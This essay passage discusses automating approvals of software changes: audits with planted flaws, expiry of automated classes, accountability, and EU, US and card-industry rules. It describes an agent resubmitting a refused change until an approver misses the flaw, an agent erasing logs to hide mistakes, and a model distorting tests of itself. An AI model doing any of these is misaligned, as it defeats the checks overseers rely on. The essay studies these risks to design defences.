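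Insurers have made many more applications eligible for accelerated underwriting. The average maximum policy that qualified rose from $800,000 in the 2019 survey to $2.1 million in Klein and Li's, and Gen Re reports that the share of applications eligible for an accelerated path grew from 42% in 2021 to 59% in 2025. Some insurers raised their limits because the pandemic made examinations difficult. One also responded to the pandemic by suspending its random holdouts until spring 2022, so it stopped measuring errors just when conditions had changed. These comparisons may partly reflect which companies answered each survey, and the insurers presumably chose their new limits deliberately. Still, among the programmes Seeman and Herzog could follow over several years, more had worsening results than improving ones. A company that loosens its rules in an emergency should set a date on which the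 old rules return automatically, and audit more until then.

Companies can also use a risk score for decisions it was not designed for. Meta first built its score for code freezes, and about 20 features there now use it. A score that predicts outages well may predict privacy risks poorly, so each new use needs its own audit.

Replacing the AI model moves the boundary between human and automated approval even if the written rules stay the same. Ona requires a senior manager to approve such a change, and that manager needs evidence. The company can run the new model on the planted flaws and on 10,000 old cases, then have experts examine the cases where the old and new models disagree. If the models disagree on 0.5% of the old cases, the experts have only 50 of them to examine. The planted flaws can reveal mistakes that both models make.

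Authors also learn what qualifies for automated approval and may split a task into pieces small enough to get it, perhaps without intending to avoid review. Bodkin and colleagues define each contribution they audit by its purpose and effect, so one contribution can include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. Auditors of approvals could likewise sample some whole tasks and judge the combined result.

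An agent can resubmit a refused change with small alterations until it passes. If the approver misses a flaw 8% of the time, and its mistakes on each attempt are unrelated, the flaw has a 57% chance of getting through within ten attempts. Each approval record should therefore link to earlier refusals, and repeated attempts should go to a person.

Incidents are usually too rare to give warning of any of this. Suppose a company automates 5,000 approvals a quarter and the rate of harmful ones doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000. More than a third of quarters would still have no harmful approvals, and some of the harm in the others would go unnoticed.

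Giving each automated class an expiry date partly makes up for this weakness. The class returns to human approval after, say, six months unless an audit of recent cases supports renewing it. Seeman and Herzog advise insurers to start by auditing a high share of cases, sometimes all of them, and scale back once they are comfortable with the results. That is sensible for software too, but the company should fix a minimum sample in advance so that audits don't stop after a long period without problems. Renewals take work, and if there are hundreds of classes, people may sign renewals as carelessly as they approve routine changes, which favours having a few well-defined classes.

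### Who may change the rules

A team should not be able to loosen the rules that delay its own changes. A company could require a named owner outside that team to propose the looser rule with audit results, and a second person to approve it. Anyone on duty should be able to pause automation without a second person's approval, since an unnecessary pause is usually easier to repair than a harmful approval. Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations must explicitly assign people to oversight and train them, since oversight does not arise by itself.

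A company that saves money through automation has a reason to read an ambiguous audit favourably, which is an argument for using outside auditors. In the scheme Bodkin and colleagues propose, auditors prepare without telling the team, rotate between teams and do not audit work they took part in. A failed audit pauses every release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures suspend the unit's right to release anything. If the audit meeting doesn't happen on time, the work goes on hold, so a team gains nothing by delaying it.

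The same rule, applied to automated approvals, would return a class of decisions to human approval whenever its audit was overdue. The scheme is still a proposal, and its auditors would need months of access to staff and confidential code. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving embedded outside auditors meaningful internal access.

### Official guidance

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on checking the models that banks rely on. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), covers testing, validation and monitoring, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance could therefore cover a bank's statistical risk score for code changes but not the AI reviewer used alongside it. Even where it applies, the guidance is not enforceable.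 The regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is part of joint guidance from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. According to the news site TechInformed, the guidance is for operators to monitor everything an AI agent does, including its tool use, and to check its reports against system logs with several independent monitoring systems. Requests to delete logs or audit records should wait for human review, which would keep an agent from erasing evidence of a mistake. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the directorate also advises increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

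Singapore launched a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026) lists human accountability at critical points among the framework's main steps. The framework also recommends auditing whether human approvals are effective. A company can do this with the same blind judging and planted flaws. If the medical company had its software and its engineers review code with identical planted flaws, it could compare the two on its own code instead of relying on results from Anthropic's testers.

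## Who answers for an automated approval

Suppose the medical company makes this comparison and its software catches more of the planted flaws than its engineers do. If only error rates mattered, the software should take over the approvals. Some people would still object because they want an approval to come from someone who can answer for it.

### What a person adds

A patient who learns that a doctor read her file after losing permission to see it may want to know who allowed this and why, and to dispute it with someone who can put it right. Nobody can dismiss or sue a program. *AI Principles*, guidance from the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, states that AI systems "cannot accept or take on responsibility". Companies should therefore not let them give management approvals or fill any other role that requires formally accepting responsibility.

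Not all of these wishes require a person to approve each change. The company is answerable to the patient whoever approved the twelve lines, and it can name an employee who answers for all approvals of that kind. Human approval doesn't guarantee a reason, since a reviewer who clicked "approve" after a minute may have none to give. A fixed rule provides an exact reason, but a language model's stated reason is less reliable.

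Someone who disputes a decision does need a person to respond, but usually after the decision has been made. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight concentrates on the operator and should also examine whether the people affected can understand and question the decision. The patient could do neither before the release, even with a human reviewer, because nobody tells patients about changes to a permissions service. A notice of the breach and a phone number that a person answers would help her more. Victims of the Instagram takeovers said they had no such route.

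The argument is strongest when a decision trades one group's interests against another's. Letting doctors keep access for ten minutes makes the service faster for hospital staff but reduces patients' privacy. A program might predict both effects perfectly, but that wouldn't settle whether patients should accept less privacy. Someone with the standing to make that choice has to make it and defend it. Once that person has ruled that access must end immediately, checking whether a change obeys the rule is a question of accuracy, so whoever or whatever checks more accurately should do it. The argument therefore supports having people set the rules and decide cases the rules don't settle, but not having them sign off on every change.

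### Human oversight as cover

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. It concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that could not defend an algorithm on its merits can satisfy critics by promising that an official will check the results. The agency then adopts the algorithm, and the official takes the blame when it fails.

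Before the agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice and produce evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the proposed way, and would then have the public review the case.

A software company can also use human approval to avoid blame, even if its reviewers miss most harmful changes. But Green's criticism doesn't favour automated approval, since removing a useless check leaves the flawed system in place. The criticism also applies mainly to untested oversight. A company could answer it by planting flaws as a test and showing that its reviewers caught most of them.

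Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how an operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The board also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that the car's operator had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator had neglected her duty, but Uber had asked her to watch for a rare failure, which people do badly, and had earlier cut the operators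 in each car from two to one. An engineer who has to approve an agent's commands, when almost all of them are harmless, is in a similar position.

### Making the rule-setter answerable

The alternative is to hold responsible whoever decides which changes software may approve. That person chooses the risk limit, the exclusions and the AI model, and so has far more influence over the number of wrong approvals than any single reviewer.

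American law does something similar for company accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have recently evaluated them, but they don't check every payment. The PCI Security Standards Council accepts a comparable arrangement for AI that installs software updates. Depending on the risk, a responsible person may give blanket approval or approve each system separately. The Council also wants one individual to be ultimately responsible for an AI system's actions.

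If the person who sets the approval rules lacks real control, the company has only shifted blame to someone more senior who also has little power to prevent failures. The rule-setter needs the authority to pause automation, even if this delays a launch, and a budget for the human reviews that follow. She also needs audit results for each class of change, the history of any incident traced to an approval, and notice before anyone replaces the model.

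Suppose each automated class expires every six months and a proper renewal takes a day. Renewing 20 classes would take 40 days a year, which one person can manage alongside other work. Renewing 300 classes would mean 600 renewals a year, or more than two every working day, which is more than one person could do.

If her bonus depends on fast releases, the company also needs an outside check, such as the independent assessor that the FTC ordered Meta to use.

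### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as refusing a loan. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. According to guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, token human involvement does not exempt a decision from the article, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result.

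The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation of the score, because the lender might be unable to give one and the agency would have no duty to.

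In February 2025 the court added a duty to give reasons. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that such a customer is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The law can therefore require reasons for a decision without requiring a person to make it.

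Article 22 will rarely apply to a code change, because an edit to a permissions service isn't a decision about a particular person. It could apply to a program that shuts someone out of an account they depend on. The SCHUFA reasoning is still a useful test inside a company. If engineers approve nearly everything that a risk score rates as safe, the decision is automated, even if the record shows that a person approved it.

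*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a weak safeguard because people can know about a bias and still have it.

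In most cases, Article 14 would allow a human on the loop. It requires separate confirmation by people for only one kind of result, the identification of someone by a remote biometric system such as face recognition. At least two competent people must confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Systems for uses on a separate list, which includes recruitment and credit scoring, are also normally high-risk. According to a published guide to *Article 6*, a listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk and, for example, improves human work without replacing human decisions. Its provider must document the reasoning, and systems that profile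 people cannot use the exemption. An AI system that only advises can therefore qualify for the exemption more easily than one that approves.

An AI that approves ordinary code changes usually falls into neither group. It might fall into one if it served as a safety component of an electricity network. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the American law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that under the Commission's draft guidance, an AI component can be high-risk, whatever its stated purpose, because of how the product could realistically fail.

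None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Amendments postponed them, as the law firm Lewis Silkin describes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

### When yes and no need different rules

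California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not the software, may "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. The banned actions do not include approval, so an insurer can let software approve clear cases. The law also reserves "a determination of medical necessity" for clinicians. A cautious insurer might read that as covering approvals too, but an older rule in the same section restricts only denials and changes.

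This asymmetry makes sense because a wrong denial can leave a patient without care, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money. For software launches, a wrong approval is the more serious error because it can harm people who don't know about the decision. A wrong hold annoys a product team, which will complain within days.

| Decision | Harm from a wrong yes | Harm from a wrong no | What software could decide alone |
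|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a treatment | Insurer pays for unneeded care | Patient goes without care | Yes |
| Letting strangers message children | Children meet abusers | Launch is late | No |
| Resetting a password | Stranger reads private messages | Owner stays locked out | Neither, without strong proof of identity |

A useful rule is to let software act alone on whichever answer, yes or no, leads to mistakes that are less harmful, easier to reverse and more likely to affect someone who will complain. The PCI Security Standards Council applies a version of this rule to cyberattacks. AI may isolate a system or slow its traffic without human approval because these steps fail safely, though the Council warns that an attacker could exploit this power to shut a service down. Answering "no" is not always safe either, since doctors need a hospital's records.

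Requiring a person to give the dangerous answer also achieves little if that person doesn't examine the case. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had selected the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the process covered low-cost tests and sped up payment. A doctor had formally made each decision, but could have told the patient very little about the reasons for it.

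### Separation of duties and code audits

Separation of duties means that no one person controls every step of a sensitive process. In software, the person who writes a change should not be its only approver, so that one careless or dishonest employee can't put harmful code into a live system.

Many business customers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses how the supplier protects systems and data. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, sets the standard. Its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) require a company to authorise, test and approve changes, among other steps, but do not specify who or what approves them. An accompanying note calls for "a process" to approve changes before they take effect. The AICPA revised such notes, called points of focus, in 2022. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC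 2 Reports* says they now emphasise that nobody should approve or test their own work. AAFCPAs (2023), another accounting firm, stresses that the criteria have not changed and that points of focus are only considerations.

Vercel is right that SOC 2 requires an orderly process for changes, not specifically manual peer review. It also argues that automation improved its records, since 52% of approvals under the old system had no documentation and every change now has a written risk assessment. Vercel writes that it stayed compliant throughout, but cites no auditor's opinion. Intercom reports that it worked with its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that its AI reviews and their records meet SOC 2 and several other standards. That is better evidence, but it is still Intercom's account of what the auditor accepted.

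Even if an auditor accepted the AI's approvals, that would not show that the AI catches harmful changes. A SOC 2 auditor assesses whether controls are suitably designed and, in a Type 2 report, whether they worked over a period. The auditor might sample 40 changes and find a recorded approval for each, without learning what share of planted flaws the AI would have stopped.

Companies that handle card payments must also follow the card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS. According to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard, code reviews may be manual, automated or both. Manual reviews have further conditions: a knowledgeable person other than the author must review the change, and management must approve it before release. Read literally, this part of the standard sets more conditions for human review than for automated review.

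The standard has separate rules on approving changes, and the PCI Security Standards Council's guidance on AI leaves approval to people. The guidance also advises against fully automating the path from writing code to releasing it. It recommends a "human-in-the-loop", meaning someone who oversees the whole process but does not necessarily approve each change. A company could probably follow this advice by having a responsible person authorise a defined class of changes in advance. The Council is stricter about its own audits. Its *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) allows AI to analyse data and review documents, but requires a human assessor to make the critical judgments.

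None of this wording settles what separation of duties means when AI writes the code. Intercom let its AI system approve 497 changes that Claude had written. Separate accounts for the author and the reviewer would satisfy a simple reading of the rule, but two copies of one model can make the same mistake, and an engineer who can edit both copies' instructions controls the whole process. At a minimum, the person who directs the writing agent should not be able to change the approver's rules. Human approval has the same problem if the person directing the agent is also the only reviewer, because she is in effect approving her own work.

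Intercom holds the engineer who ships a change accountable for the outcome, even if only AI approved it. The company expects her to watch the release and be ready to undo it. This is reasonable for a crash that appears within minutes. But a flaw like the stale permission would not show on any graph, so she would take the blame for a failure she had little chance of catching.

### Who signs off a new AI model

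AI developers still have people make their largest approval decision, whether to release a new model. They describe the procedure in published safety frameworks, which they revise often, so it may differ between versions.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone they designate. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the decision-maker may reject. The board can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and shared the decision with the board and with a trust that elects some of its members. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 with one built around regular public risk reports. Google DeepMind's Frontier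 Safety Framework of February 2025 names no individual, but once a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, it requires an "appropriate corporate governance body" to find the safety case adequate before general release.

The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic come close to holding the rule-setter responsible, because the people who sign off also control the budget and the release date. They also have a strong commercial interest in releasing the model. OpenAI's board can overrule them, but only if it learns of a problem in time. Google DeepMind's wording makes it harder for an outsider to know whom to ask for reasons.

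Much of the evidence these people see comes from software. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, supplemented by "deep dives" such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. Automated tests suit questions with checkable answers, but models can become too capable for them. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had reached the top of most of its automated tests for AI research ability, so these no longer helped to rule out a dangerous level. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of staff, up to 17% of their colleagues could plausibly have disagreed.

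Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that tested it and to analyse the results. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to distort the measurements. An executive who signs off on a release based on such evidence needs to know which results depend on the model's own work, and to have someone reproduce the important ones without using the model.
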